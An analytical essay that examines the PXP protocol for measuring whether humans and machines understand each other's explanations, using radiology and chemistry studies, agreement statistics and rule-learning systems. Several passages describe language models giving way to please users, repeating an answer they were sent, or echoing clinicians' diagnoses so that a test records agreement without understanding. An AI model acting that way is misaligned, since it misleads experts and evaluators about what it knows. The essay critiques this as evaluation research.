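REJECT has the opposite problem, because an expert who follows every word but disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation has to send it, and the session then fails for that expert. If the radiologist concluded from the opacification that the patient had Covid, both comparisons would fail and the table would require a REJECT. Conversely, the human cannot make sense of either the lucky machine's explanation or the incomprehensible machine's, but can send the lucky machine the milder tag only because its prediction was right. The choice between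 REFUTE and REJECT therefore depends on how much the parties disagree about, rather than how much they understand.

In the 2022 paper, Srinivasan and colleagues had made refutations more informative by requiring them to include a counterexample. Suppose the machine's reason for "not Covid" is that the heart is enlarged. An expert could show that this is too general by producing a patient with an enlarged heart who did have Covid, or too specific by producing one with a normal heart and no Covid. To find either patient, the expert has to know what the reason implies for other cases, which someone who didn't understand the explanation could hardly know. For the X-ray, Srinivasan and colleagues also wanted the radiologist to mark the area of the lung. In PXP, a refutation still carries the sender's own prediction and explanation, which may well show that the sender understood, but the definition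 of intelligibility uses only the tags.

### Agreeing with one's own explanation

The compliant machine's session counts as two-way intelligible although only the machine changed its explanation. The human refuted the machine's first explanation and supplied another, which the machine adopted and the human then ratified. The tags are the same whether the human understood the first explanation and saw what was wrong with it, or found it as opaque as the lucky machine's and simply recognized their own words when they came back.

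The human's RATIFY adds very little here, because the only other permitted reply to REVISE is to end the session. If the human ends it, the session is intelligible only for the machine. Whether it also counts as intelligible for the human therefore depends on whether the human acknowledges the machine's change of mind. With the helpful machine, the roles are reversed. The human revises, and the session counts as intelligible for the machine because the machine ratifies a view that it had proposed itself.

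When the parties agree immediately, the type of intelligibility also depends on how the session ends. If the human ratifies the machine's first message and someone then closes the session, it is one-way intelligible for the human. If the machine also sends a RATIFY before the close, the session is two-way intelligible, even though the human has told the machine nothing new. Mestha and colleagues let a session continue until both parties have ratified, so quick agreement normally ends as two-way intelligibility. They call such sessions a "degenerate" form of strong intelligibility because the parties agreed from the start.

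A stricter definition could give a party credit only for ratifying or revising in response to an explanation that came from the other party. The compliant session would then be intelligible for the machine only, and the helpful session and immediate agreement for the human only. Meeting this definition would still not prove understanding, because a machine that gives way to please its user would pass, and so would a tired doctor who approves everything. But two-way intelligibility would at least require each party to respond to an explanation from the other.

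### When the tags and the axioms coincide

Baskar and colleagues do not claim that tags guarantee understanding. They state conditions, which they call actuation constraints, under which the tags are a correct guide to the axioms. For each party there are two:

- If the predictions match and the explanations agree, the party ratifies the other's explanation in the sense of the confirmation axiom.
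- If the party goes from less than full agreement to full agreement by revising its view, its performance improves.

A session that is one-way intelligible for the human satisfies at least one of the axioms, because it contains a RATIFY or a REVISE from the human. If it is a RATIFY, both comparisons succeeded, so by the constraint on ratifying, the confirmation axiom applies. If it is a REVISE, the human moved to full agreement, so by the constraint on revising, the human's performance improved and the performance axiom applies. The same argument works for the machine. The converse does not hold, because the radiologist's lone refutation satisfies an axiom but not the definition.

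The definitions depend mostly on the constraint about revising, which equates coming to agree with getting better. That is true when the other party is right. But a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis for the machine's wrong one also moves to full agreement and sends REVISE, so the session is one-way intelligible for the doctor even though the doctor's performance has got worse. Mestha and colleagues met a version of this problem with real chemists, after dropping a check that let the machine revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. They describe as "paradoxical" the result that the human's replies could be intelligible to the machine without improving its performance.

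Baskar and colleagues' model includes an oracle, an infallible source of predictions that either party can consult. They show that if one party has the oracle's answer for a case and the session ends in full agreement, both parties have the right prediction. This result assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. The assumption fails if, for example, numbers match when they are within 5 of each other, because 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 does not match 108. Without an oracle, two parties can agree on a wrong prediction even in a two-way intelligible session.

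In the proof, then, whether the tags show understanding depends on whether the constraints hold, and that can't be determined from the tags. An experimenter would have to measure performance separately, which is difficult with experts for the same reasons that the explanatory effect was hard to measure in them.

Baskar and colleagues accept that an approach based only on the syntax of messages can establish a limited amount about something as complex as intelligibility. They suggest three partial remedies: more elaborate conditions for choosing a tag, comparisons that take account of what the explanations mean, and a logic with more than two values. A third value would help most with refutation, because a doctor could record that they cannot tell whether the explanations agree. Baskar and colleagues note that the doctor could then ask the machine a further question, though PXP currently has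 no message for this.

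## What happened when experts' sessions were scored this way?

Baskar and colleagues applied the tags to judgments that a radiologist had made in 2020, before the protocol existed. Mestha and colleagues later ran live sessions with a language model on the machine's side. Most sessions passed in both studies, but a session can pass for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

### Thirty chest X-rays

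Khincha and colleagues showed a radiologist from Britain's National Health Service 30 X-rays from their test set. The radiologist diagnosed each image before seeing the machine's prediction, then rated the machine's explanations, without being shown the true answer at any point. Srinivasan and colleagues later tabulated the radiologist's opinion of each prediction and its written explanation, and Baskar and colleagues added the tags.

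| Explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Radiologist unsure | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 RATIFY |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 REFUTE |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 REFUTE, 2 REJECT |

The X-ray system could not respond to criticism, so each session ended after a single reply from the radiologist. Under the definition, which requires a RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT, 17 of the 30 sessions (57 per cent) were one-way intelligible for the radiologist. Under the axioms, refuting an explanation is also a sign of understanding it, so the 11 refuted explanations bring the total to 28 (93 per cent). The total would be 30 if the two rejections counted as refutations, as they did when Srinivasan and colleagues first analysed these judgments.

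The radiologist's comments would be better evidence than any of these totals. Baskar and colleagues report that the radiologist added a clarification in 28 cases, all except the two rejections. An analyst could check how many of these clarifications are as informative as the remark about the missed opacification.

The tags depend on some choices that the protocol doesn't settle. In three cases the radiologist thought the prediction was wrong and the explanation incomplete. Both comparisons then fail, which normally means REJECT, but Baskar and colleagues assigned REFUTE. The protocol also has no rule for a radiologist who is unsure. Applied strictly, the protocol would give five rejections, or nine if being unsure counts as a mismatch. The 17 ratified cases would be unaffected, but the total under the axioms would fall from 28 to 25 or 21.

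The radiologist found 17 explanations sufficient, all of them for predictions the radiologist thought correct, and found none sufficient for the nine predictions the radiologist did not think correct. This is partly expected, because a radiologist who sees signs of Covid will probably find something missing from a list of reasons against it. But it is hard to tell from this pattern whether the radiologist was judging the explanation or the prediction. The clearest sign that the radiologist judged them separately is the four cases where the radiologist accepted the prediction but still found fault with the explanation.

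The radiologist's ratings of pictures are another reason for caution. Khincha and colleagues also supplied a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the neural network, and a baseline, which was a plain outline of the lungs unrelated to the network's decision. The radiologist rated the heat map useful for 14 images, the written explanation for 17 and the outline for 21. The 17 useful explanations are probably the same 17 that the later table lists as sufficient. If so, the RATIFY tags are based on a judgment that rated the outline useful more often than the machine's reasons, even though the outline contains no reasons to understand.

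The written explanation did beat its own baseline, a table of the machine's estimates marked low, medium or high. The radiologist found the explanation at least somewhat useful in 18 cases, and judged it better than the table in 13 of them and equal to it in the other five. This suggests that picking out the relevant findings helped, though the comparison is still the radiologist's opinion about usefulness.

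### The cases where the radiologist was unsure

A radiologist has the most to learn from a machine's explanation when unsure of the diagnosis. Khincha and colleagues counted five such images, and the machine was right about four of them. In the later table, the radiologist is unsure about four predictions, and all four explanations are incomplete or incorrect. The machine's predictions apparently could have helped in these cases, but its explanations did not satisfy the radiologist.

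The two sets of figures differ slightly. In the 2020 paper, the radiologist agreed with the machine on 19 images, disagreed on six and was unsure about five, whereas the later table has 21, five and four. Perhaps the first set uses the diagnoses the radiologist made before seeing the machine's, and the second uses opinions formed afterwards. If so, the radiologist switched to agreeing with the machine at least twice, but no REVISE tag records this. The difference could also be a recording error.

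It is also unclear whether the radiologist or the machine was right when they disagreed. The machine was correct on about 97 per cent of its full test set, but most of those images were not of Covid patients, and it missed seven of the 30 that were. For the radiologist's 30 images, Khincha and colleagues compare the machine's answers with the true ones only where the radiologist was unsure. In the other disagreements, either could have been wrong.

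The radiologist probably already knew the categories used in the machine's explanations. A radiologist from the National Health Service had labelled the Covid images used to train the neural network to recognize opacification, and Khincha and colleagues thank only one radiologist in their acknowledgements. If this was the same person, another reader might have found the explanations harder to follow.

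Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a second radiologist refuted different explanations than the first did, but they don't give the results. They take this as evidence that intelligibility depends on the recipient. That is plausible, but one person's ratings may also vary from day to day. Asking the first radiologist to rate the same explanations again would have shown how much of the difference was due to the change of radiologist.

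### Sessions with a language model

Mestha and colleagues presented their working version of the protocol at a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The machine was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that is now several generations old. A scheduling program alternated turns between the human side and the model. Yuan and colleagues write that the program stored every message in a shared database and gave it to the other party as context for the next reply.

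The two tasks, with 20 cases each, were diagnosing chest X-rays and working out how to synthesize drug molecules. The X-ray sessions used a database of recorded answers in place of a radiologist. In the drug task, the human was a chemist who was also an author of the paper, and two other chemists also took part. A second language model judged whether explanations agreed, though the chemists chose their own tags.

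The scores for the human side were as follows.

| Intelligible for the human | What the human side had to send | Share of sessions | Sessions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | At least one RATIFY or REVISE, and no REJECT | 85–95% | 17–19 |
| Strongly | Only RATIFY or REVISE | 20–60% | 4–12 |
| Ultra-strongly | Only RATIFY or REVISE, with at least one REVISE | 0% | 0 |

With 20 cases, each session changes the result by five percentage points. A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 95 per cent, and 19 out of 20 with a true rate of about 76 to 99 per cent. The differences within the top row are therefore too small to interpret.

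In the X-ray task, the label "intelligible for the human" is misleading because no human was there to understand Claude's answers. A session passed when the second language model judged that Claude's explanation agreed with a stored one and the diagnoses also matched. This may still be a useful check on Claude's answers.

The database also made one result inevitable. It could not change its stored answers, so it could never send REVISE. The number of X-ray sessions that were ultra-strongly intelligible for it therefore had to be zero, however good the explanations were.

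The strongly intelligible sessions are the ones in which the human side agreed immediately. A REVISE from the human side would have made any of them ultra-strongly intelligible, and no session was, so every human reply must have been a RATIFY, including the first. The figure of 20 to 60 per cent is therefore the share of cases in which the chemist or the database accepted Claude's first prediction and explanation. It is good evidence of how often Claude's first answer was acceptable, but a chemist who already knew the synthesis could have ratified it without learning anything.

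In the other sessions that passed, the human side refuted at least one message and later sent a RATIFY or REVISE. The database could only have sent a RATIFY, because its answer stayed the same. Claude must have moved towards the stored answer until the second model accepted that the two matched. Like the compliant machine, a model can do this just by repeating the answer it has been sent.

### Why longer sessions score higher

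Mestha and colleagues found that the share of intelligible sessions rose with the number of messages. The definition of "intelligible" would produce a rise even if nobody's understanding improved. Some of the rise may still reflect better understanding, since a chemist who objects to an unclear explanation and receives a better one may well understand more.

One RATIFY permanently satisfies the first condition, however many refutations the session also contains. After that, only a REJECT can make the session fail. This version's rules don't allow a REJECT in the early messages, so the share of intelligible sessions can't decrease until one is allowed.

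To see how large this effect could be, imagine a judge who pays no attention to the explanations. The judge ratifies each message with probability 0.4 and otherwise refutes it, never rejects, and stops after the first ratification. The probability that a session has become one-way intelligible after *n* replies is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^n

This is 40 per cent after one reply, 64 after two, 78 after three, 87 after four and 92 after five. In a session of the maximum ten messages, the human side can reply four or five times, depending on who opens. So this judge would find 87 or 92 per cent of sessions one-way intelligible, and would find 40 per cent strongly intelligible, namely those where the first reply was a RATIFY. Both results are within the ranges that Mestha and colleagues report.

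A score that a completely inattentive judge could achieve is weak evidence of understanding, even though the chemists were surely not answering at random and the probability of 0.4 is only an example. A better test would be to give the human side some explanations written for other cases. If the share of intelligible sessions still rose towards 90 per cent, the extra messages would account for most of the rise. If the share stayed low, the human side would at least be responding to the content of the explanations.

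The limit on messages matters for the same reason. If two teams test equally good systems on equally skilled chemists, but one team stops after four messages and the other after ten, the second team will usually report a higher score. Any comparison of their scores has to account for the difference in session length.

### The chemists

The drug task is more informative because real people took part and could send REVISE whenever they wanted, so ultra-strongly intelligible sessions could have occurred. None did, which means that no chemist sent a REVISE in a session without also refuting or rejecting something.

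Some chemists may have revised their views despite the zero in the table. Suppose a chemist objects to a proposed reaction, Claude explains why it would work, and the chemist accepts the point. The chemist has sent REFUTE and then REVISE, so the session counts only as one-way intelligible. Yet a careful expert might be expected to learn from a machine this way, objecting first and accepting only a good answer. A count of the chemists' REVISE tags would be more useful than the zero.

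Even then, a REVISE would show only that a chemist had changed an answer. To test whether the chemist had learned anything, an experimenter could hide Claude's messages after the session and ask the chemist for a synthesis of a related molecule. The chemist who was also an author would not be the ideal subject, because someone who helped design the study knows what the team hopes to find.

This version's looser meaning of REVISE makes it easy to get the "paradoxical" result on the machine's side, which is intelligibility without better performance. If a chemist points out that a reagent would destroy part of the molecule, the model can switch to another reagent that would destroy the same part and still send REVISE.

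Another oddity is that the less expert of the two additional chemists did better, by chance. Such reversals happen easily in small samples. If one chemist's sessions passed 90 per cent of the time in the long run and another's passed 80 per cent, the second chemist would still come out ahead in about one comparison in eight, with 20 cases each. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so two chemists may not start from equally good proposals. A proper comparison of experts would need more of them and would have to give each the same opening answers.

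Mestha and colleagues conclude that their results support the protocol's ability to capture one-way and two-way intelligibility. The results show that a program can run such sessions and that the sessions can be sorted by their tags. But to show that the tags capture intelligibility, we would need an independent measure of understanding, to see whether people in the sessions that passed did better on it than people in the sessions that failed.

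*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) goes further and states that the protocol's effectiveness "has been verified" in radiology and drug discovery. The radiology evidence consists of one radiologist's single replies and a database. No replication with other experts seems to have appeared by late 2026. Yuan and colleagues' April 2026 survey still bases its description of the protocol on the 2024 version of the language-model study.

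## What does a rate of agreement measure?

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the expert ends up accepting the machine's prediction, its explanation or both. The share of language-model sessions that passed for the human side, 85 to 95 per cent, is a similar measure. If a hospital reports that its radiologists agreed with a diagnostic system in 90 per cent of cases, they may have followed the system's reasons and found them good. The same rate could also come from chance, from knowledge that both already had, from one deferring to the other, or from a lenient judge of whether two explanations agree.

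### Agreement by chance

Two parties who answer at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share to expect from two parties who keep their usual proportions of "yes" and "no" but answer independently, then

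κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a radiologist and a machine each decide whether 100 X-rays show Covid. Both say yes to 80 and no to 10. They disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five, so each says yes 85 times in total. If their answers were independent but each still said yes 85 per cent of the time, both would say yes in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 per cent of cases and no in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent, giving an expected agreement of 74.5 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which means their agreement is about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect. A machine that said yes to every X-ray would still agree with this radiologist 85 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

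Kappa changes a great deal when one answer is very common, even if the agreement rate stays at 90 per cent:

| Each party says yes | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.76 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the two parties never say no to the same X-ray, so they agree slightly less than chance would predict.

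This happens with real experts too. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for use during breast cancer surgery, two pathologists made 146 paired evaluations. They disagreed on whether tumour was present in four (97.3 per cent agreement, kappa 0.942) and on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment in two (98.6 per cent agreement, kappa only 0.651). From these figures, the agreement expected by chance works out at about 53 per cent for tumour and 96 per cent for suitability. The second figure is so high because the pathologists accepted nearly every specimen.

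Kappa can reasonably be lower despite fewer disagreements, because when almost every specimen is suitable, two pathologists have few chances to show that they can both recognize an unsuitable one. But kappa then depends on so few cases that, on counts that roughly fit these figures, one more disagreement could cut it to about 0.4.

Other corrections give different scores. Gwet's AC1, for example, takes the expected agreement on a yes-or-no question to be 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of yes answers. For the 100 X-rays this is 25.5 per cent, and the corrected score is 0.87 instead of 0.61. Because the choice of correction can change the score this much, publishing the four counts (80, 10, 5 and 5) is more informative than publishing any single coefficient.

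### How far experts agree with each other

Whether a given rate is high also depends on how often two experts would agree on the same cases. Cleveland Clinic's *New study highlights need for collaboration in evaluating breast biopsies* describes a study that compared the diagnoses of pathologists in eight American states with those of a panel of three leading specialists. The pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis 75.3 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 96 per cent for invasive cancer, 84 per cent for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 48 per cent for atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancer).

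An agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which cases the experimenter chooses. At these rates, pathologists would match the panel in about 91 per cent of cases if the set had nine invasive cancers for every case of atypia, and in about 53 per cent if it had nine cases of atypia for every invasive cancer. A machine's rate could vary just as much even if people's understanding of the machine stayed the same.

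Specialists also disagree among themselves on hard cases. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen expert breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland assessed ten difficult lesions for atypia. Their overall agreement was 64.1 per cent, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.33. They were unanimous on two cases and split seven to six on two others. After two meetings to discuss the slides, those who took part were unanimous on four. In one case, ten of the thirteen had seen atypia before the meetings, but only three of nine saw it afterwards.

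A machine that sided with the majority in every one of these votes would match 97 of the 130 individual opinions, or about 75 per cent, and no set of answers could agree with the experts more often on average. A machine that agreed with one of these experts in 90 per cent of the cases would match that expert's habits more closely than it could match the group's.

Agreement can vary widely from one pair of experts to another. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists looked for mistakes in written reports, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one of the study's two settings, the language model DeepSeek-R1 had kappas of 0.42 to 0.57 with the radiologists. It agreed with them about as well as many of them agreed with each other.

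### What the expert already thought

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from shared knowledge. Two doctors who both know the subject can reach a kappa near 1 without talking to each other. In the drug task, the chemist and Claude agreed within three exchanges in 8 of 20 sessions, and Mestha and colleagues attribute some of this quick agreement to the large amount of information already in the model.

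A sealed answer, which is the expert's own prediction and reason, recorded before the machine's are shown, makes it possible to subtract this agreement. Suppose a chemist seals answers to 20 questions about whether a proposed reaction will work, and 14 match the machine's. After reading the machine's explanations, the chemist agrees in 18. The agreement rate is 90 per cent, but 70 points of it were there from the start. If the chemist still agrees in the original 14 cases, the explanations can have changed the chemist's mind in at most four of the six contested ones. (If the chemist now disagreed in two of the 14, all six contested answers must have changed to reach 18, so an experimenter needs to compare the answers case by case.)

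The agreement rate is 90 per cent whether those four changes were for better or worse. The chemist has gained four correct answers if the machine was right each time, and lost four if it was wrong each time.

The sealed reasons may show that the chemist had the same reason as the machine in only nine of the 14 matching cases. In the other five, the explanation could still teach the chemist something without changing the prediction, and an experimenter who recorded only predictions would miss this.

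Even when an expert does switch, the explanation may not be the reason, because the machine's answer usually arrives with it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately. They gave 27 non-experts up to 16 visual puzzles each. Participants first answered alone, then saw the machine's answer and could change their own, then saw its explanation and could change again. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the machine's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8 per cent). The answer hardly changed average confidence on a five-point scale (3.66 to 3.61), but the explanation raised it to 3.81.

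Explanations did much better in another of their experiments, which used logic questions in words. People who saw only the machine's answers got 48.5 per cent right, and a separate group who also read its explanations got 72.5 per cent. The machine itself got 60 per cent right, so the second group can't have reached its score just by copying the machine's answers. An explanation can clearly help people more than the answer alone, but an agreement rate can't distinguish the two experiments.

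### Seeing the machine's answer first

If experts don't record their own answer before seeing the machine's, their opinion may already be influenced by it. Even specialists can defer strongly to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were shown was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

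*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a machine's answer influences an expert's. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a machine's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the second estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate, which had a weight of 0.55, and the machine's, which had a weight of 0.44. When the experts had ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

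The study also shows that a shift towards the machine's estimate reveals little about whether the shift was an improvement. One kind of genetic test requires a tumour share of at least 25 per cent, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can mislead a doctor. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the machine's side of the threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Yet the estimates improved overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points. Some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the machine, since experts do not always give the same estimate twice and the study had no second round without assistance.

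It is less clear whether the order of presentation affects how well doctors do. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to see a language model's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent for their unaided answers. The difference between the two orders was not significant (p = .22), but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap and could easily have missed a three-point one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

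This doesn't show that the clinicians were thinking independently. The model alone scored about 87 per cent, so a clinician who copied it would have scored well too. When a model is better than an expert, the expert can raise their score by deferring to it as well as by understanding it.

Experiments with other kinds of participants and tasks have had mixed results. In *First Impressions* (2026), consumers who read an AI summary before other people's reviews gave ratings that followed the summary more closely than those who read it afterwards. Committing to an answer first, however, does not seem to stop people from changing it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who diagnosed each patient before seeing the machine's suggestions later corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, though they sometimes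 abandoned right ones.

The machine's answer can also shift towards the expert's. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, even when the clinician had already entered an opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3 per cent when the model had.

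*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in simulations with 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. The models shared at least three diagnoses with an expert clinician's list in 65.8 per cent of runs when they hadn't seen the list, and in 93.5 per cent when they had. Seeing a good list helped them, partly because they could repeat the right diagnosis from it. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it less often than when working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between models, and newer ones may be more independent. But when a doctor gives an opinion, then asks for the machine's and finds that they match, the machine may have just repeated the doctor's opinion. To avoid this, the experimenter has to seal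 the machine's answer too, by recording it before the machine sees the doctor's.

### Judging whether two explanations agree

Predictions are usually easy to compare, but deciding whether two explanations give the same reason takes judgment. In Mestha and colleagues' X-ray task, a second language model made that judgment. Its prompt was along the lines of "Are these two reports consistent with each other?", and its reply was limited to ten tokens, or a few words. Consistency is a low standard for this purpose. "The heart is enlarged" and "there is no fluid around the lungs" are consistent, but they are different findings, and a doctor who gives one as a reason may never have considered the other.

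A lenient judge can raise the agreement rate considerably. Let *a* be the true share of cases in which the explanations agree, *s* the share of those that the judge passes, and *f* the share of disagreeing explanations that the judge also passes. The measured rate is then

m = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose half the explanations really agree, and the judge passes all of these along with 40 per cent of the others. The measured rate, *m*, is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent. An experimenter who knows the share of agreeing explanations the judge passes (*s*) and the share of the others it passes (*f*) can recover the true rate as (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), which here gives (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 50 per cent. To find *s* and *f*, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

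In *CGBench*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) used a language model to judge whether other models' explanations of genetic evidence matched those of expert curators. Two explanations matched if they referred to the same evidence and drew the same conclusion from it. They scored the judge against a small set of human decisions using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed matches and false ones. The judge scored 0.615 when it was given only the two explanations and 0.744 when it was also given the question they answered. Adding the scientific paper did not improve the score further, which was then 0.723.

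They then applied the better judge to cases that the models had classified correctly. GPT-4o's explanations matched the curators' in only 48.6 per cent of these, so the model often gave a different reason for the right prediction. After it had seen 30 examples of the curators' work, the figure rose to 70.4 per cent. Queen and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up the curators' style, which made its explanations seem to the judge more like theirs. If so, *f* had also risen, and part of the gain was not real agreement.

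Other checks also leave room for doubt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared a person's judgments with a model judge's. Each decided which of two generated explanations was closer to its expected version. They made the same choice in 64 of 100 comparisons and opposite choices in three. In the other 33, only one of them found a difference. The judge was seldom badly wrong, but a yes-or-no verdict turns many of these close calls into agreements or disagreements.

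Law seems to be harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on a related question, whether passages from a court case were enough to explain its predicted outcome. The better kappas were between 0.2 and 0.4, and even these are uncertain because there were only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

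A more careful procedure can at least separate questions that a one-line prompt combines. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compares explanations of why a text seems to be by a person or an AI. It first groups the items that make the same point, without seeing their justifications. It then sees the justifications and decides whether they rest on the same property of the evidence. Two people audited its decisions on 32 documents. Applied to X-rays, this procedure would distinguish two doctors who both mention the left lung from two who see the same thing there.

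### What agreement rates are good for

Despite these problems, agreement rates have two advantages. A hospital can collect them from ordinary work without running an experiment, and they can be used even when the correct answer isn't known. When thirteen specialists split seven to six on a case, there is little basis for judging accuracy, but each specialist can still say whether they accept the machine's answer and why.

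A persistent refusal to agree can be especially useful, because it's worth knowing that an expert found a fault or got lost. The refusal alone doesn't show which happened, but asking the expert for a reason often will.

Readers can agree with a machine about equally often but differ in how often they are right when they disagree with it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants, senior residents and junior residents in Singapore all agreed with the machine in 81 to 84 per cent of readings. When they disagreed with it, the consultants were right in 145 of 319 readings (45 per cent), the senior residents in 142 of 380 (37 per cent) and the junior residents in 278 of 838 (33 per cent). A consultant's objection was therefore a better reason to look at the image again than a junior resident's.

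## How can one tell whether the machine has understood the expert?

When a radiologist points out an opacification that a machine missed, a machine that can revise may change its verdict from "not Covid" to "Covid". Perhaps it took in the reason and now gives that finding more weight, or perhaps it reversed its answer because someone objected. The new verdict and the REVISE tag are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can check whether the machine also does better on other X-rays to which the reason applies, and whether it resists when the radiologist's correction is wrong. ("Understanding" here means only that the machine can use the reason, whatever happens inside it.)

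### Rules with exceptions

PEIRS, the program that turned a pathologist's objections into rules, is the clearest long-running example. Its method, called ripple-down rules, attaches each correction as an exception to the rule that went wrong. Suppose a rule adds the comment "possible underactive thyroid" to every report with a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). One such patient already takes thyroid tablets, so the right comment is that the dose may be too low.

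1. The pathologist rejects the comment and enters the right one.
2. The pathologist picks a feature of this patient that justifies the change, here "takes thyroid tablets".
3. The system checks whether any stored patient for whom the old comment was right has the same feature.
4. If none has, the system adds the exception. Otherwise the pathologist must pick something more specific.

The pathologist corrected one report, but the reason now affects others. The next patient on tablets with a high TSH gets the new comment, while patients who take no tablets still get the old one. Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who proposed the method in 1988, thought that experts partly make up their reasons to justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it. The method still works because it needs only a reason that separates the new case from the old ones.

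PEIRS began with about 200 rules. A pathologist with no programming skills brought it to 950 in about 120 working days, or about six new rules a day, purely by refuting its conclusions and explanations. Baskar and colleagues report that it interpreted around 500 reports a day and got both the conclusion and the explanation right about 92 per cent of the time. They don't give the accuracy of the original 200 rules, so it is unclear how much of this performance came from the corrections.

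Pacific Knowledge Systems turned the method into a commercial product. One of its systems had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and had interpreted biochemistry reports for some seven million patients over nine years. It stayed in use until October 2022, by which time it was handling about 8,000 reports a day. The parent company renamed itself Beamtree in August 2021, according to MobiHealthNews. Beamtree still offers a version that clinicians can manage without programming, according to *RippleDown Expert*, its listing on the British government's marketplace.

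A white paper by Beamtree (2023) describes 7.5 million reports that 185 of these rule collections processed in 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories sent out 85.4 per cent of the reports without a person checking them. The rest had patterns that the system did not recognize or that a pathologist had marked for checking. The 85.4 per cent is the company's own figure, and it measures how far the laboratories trusted the rules, not how often the rules were right.

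Ripple-down rules only partly protect against a wrong correction. If the pathologist had picked "over 50" as the reason for the new thyroid comment, the system would have rejected it only if a stored patient over 50 had correctly received the old comment. Otherwise, it would have accepted the reason and given the wrong comment to every patient over 50 with a high TSH who took no tablets.

### Malware and molecules

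ACUITY, a tool for detecting cyber-attacks, also takes corrections from an expert. A security specialist enters an incident from a database of logs, and a rule-learning program proposes a rule to explain it. The specialist can accept the rule, call it too general or too specific, add a constraint, or rebut it with a counterexample, which the next rule must fit. Baskar and colleagues examined the records of two sessions, and in each the specialist found fault with the explanation and the machine revised it.

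It is uncertain whether these sessions were two-way intelligible, because the specialist ended both by choosing "none", which could mean either accepting the last rule or giving up on it. The logs also don't show whether the revised rules caught other attacks. ACUITY could not have rejected a wrong prediction by the specialist, because its design assumes that the human's prediction is always correct. But machines can find faults in human explanations. Baskar and colleagues mention the Robot Scientist of 2004, which found that biologists' map of yeast metabolism was incomplete.

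The drug-design tests come closer to measuring understanding, because they compare performance with and without the expert's information. Researchers trained neural networks on 73 datasets to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. They then added chemists' knowledge about ring structures and functional groups, written as logical statements about each molecule.

| Network | Better with the knowledge | Same | Worse |
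|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 | 9 | 1 |

Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, although the counts don't show how large the improvements were. Baskar and colleagues infer that the chemists' knowledge was intelligible to the perceptron on 71 datasets and to the graph network on 63, and conclude that intelligibility depends on the machine. But the graph network may have gained less often because it could already derive some of the rings and groups from its input, a map of each molecule's atoms and bonds.

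Baskar and colleagues assign REFUTE to the datasets where a chemist's statement did not improve the network. This label is misleading, because a lack of improvement does not mean the network detected an error in the statement. The understanding was also one-sided, since chemists could not follow the resulting models.

### Revising because the user objected

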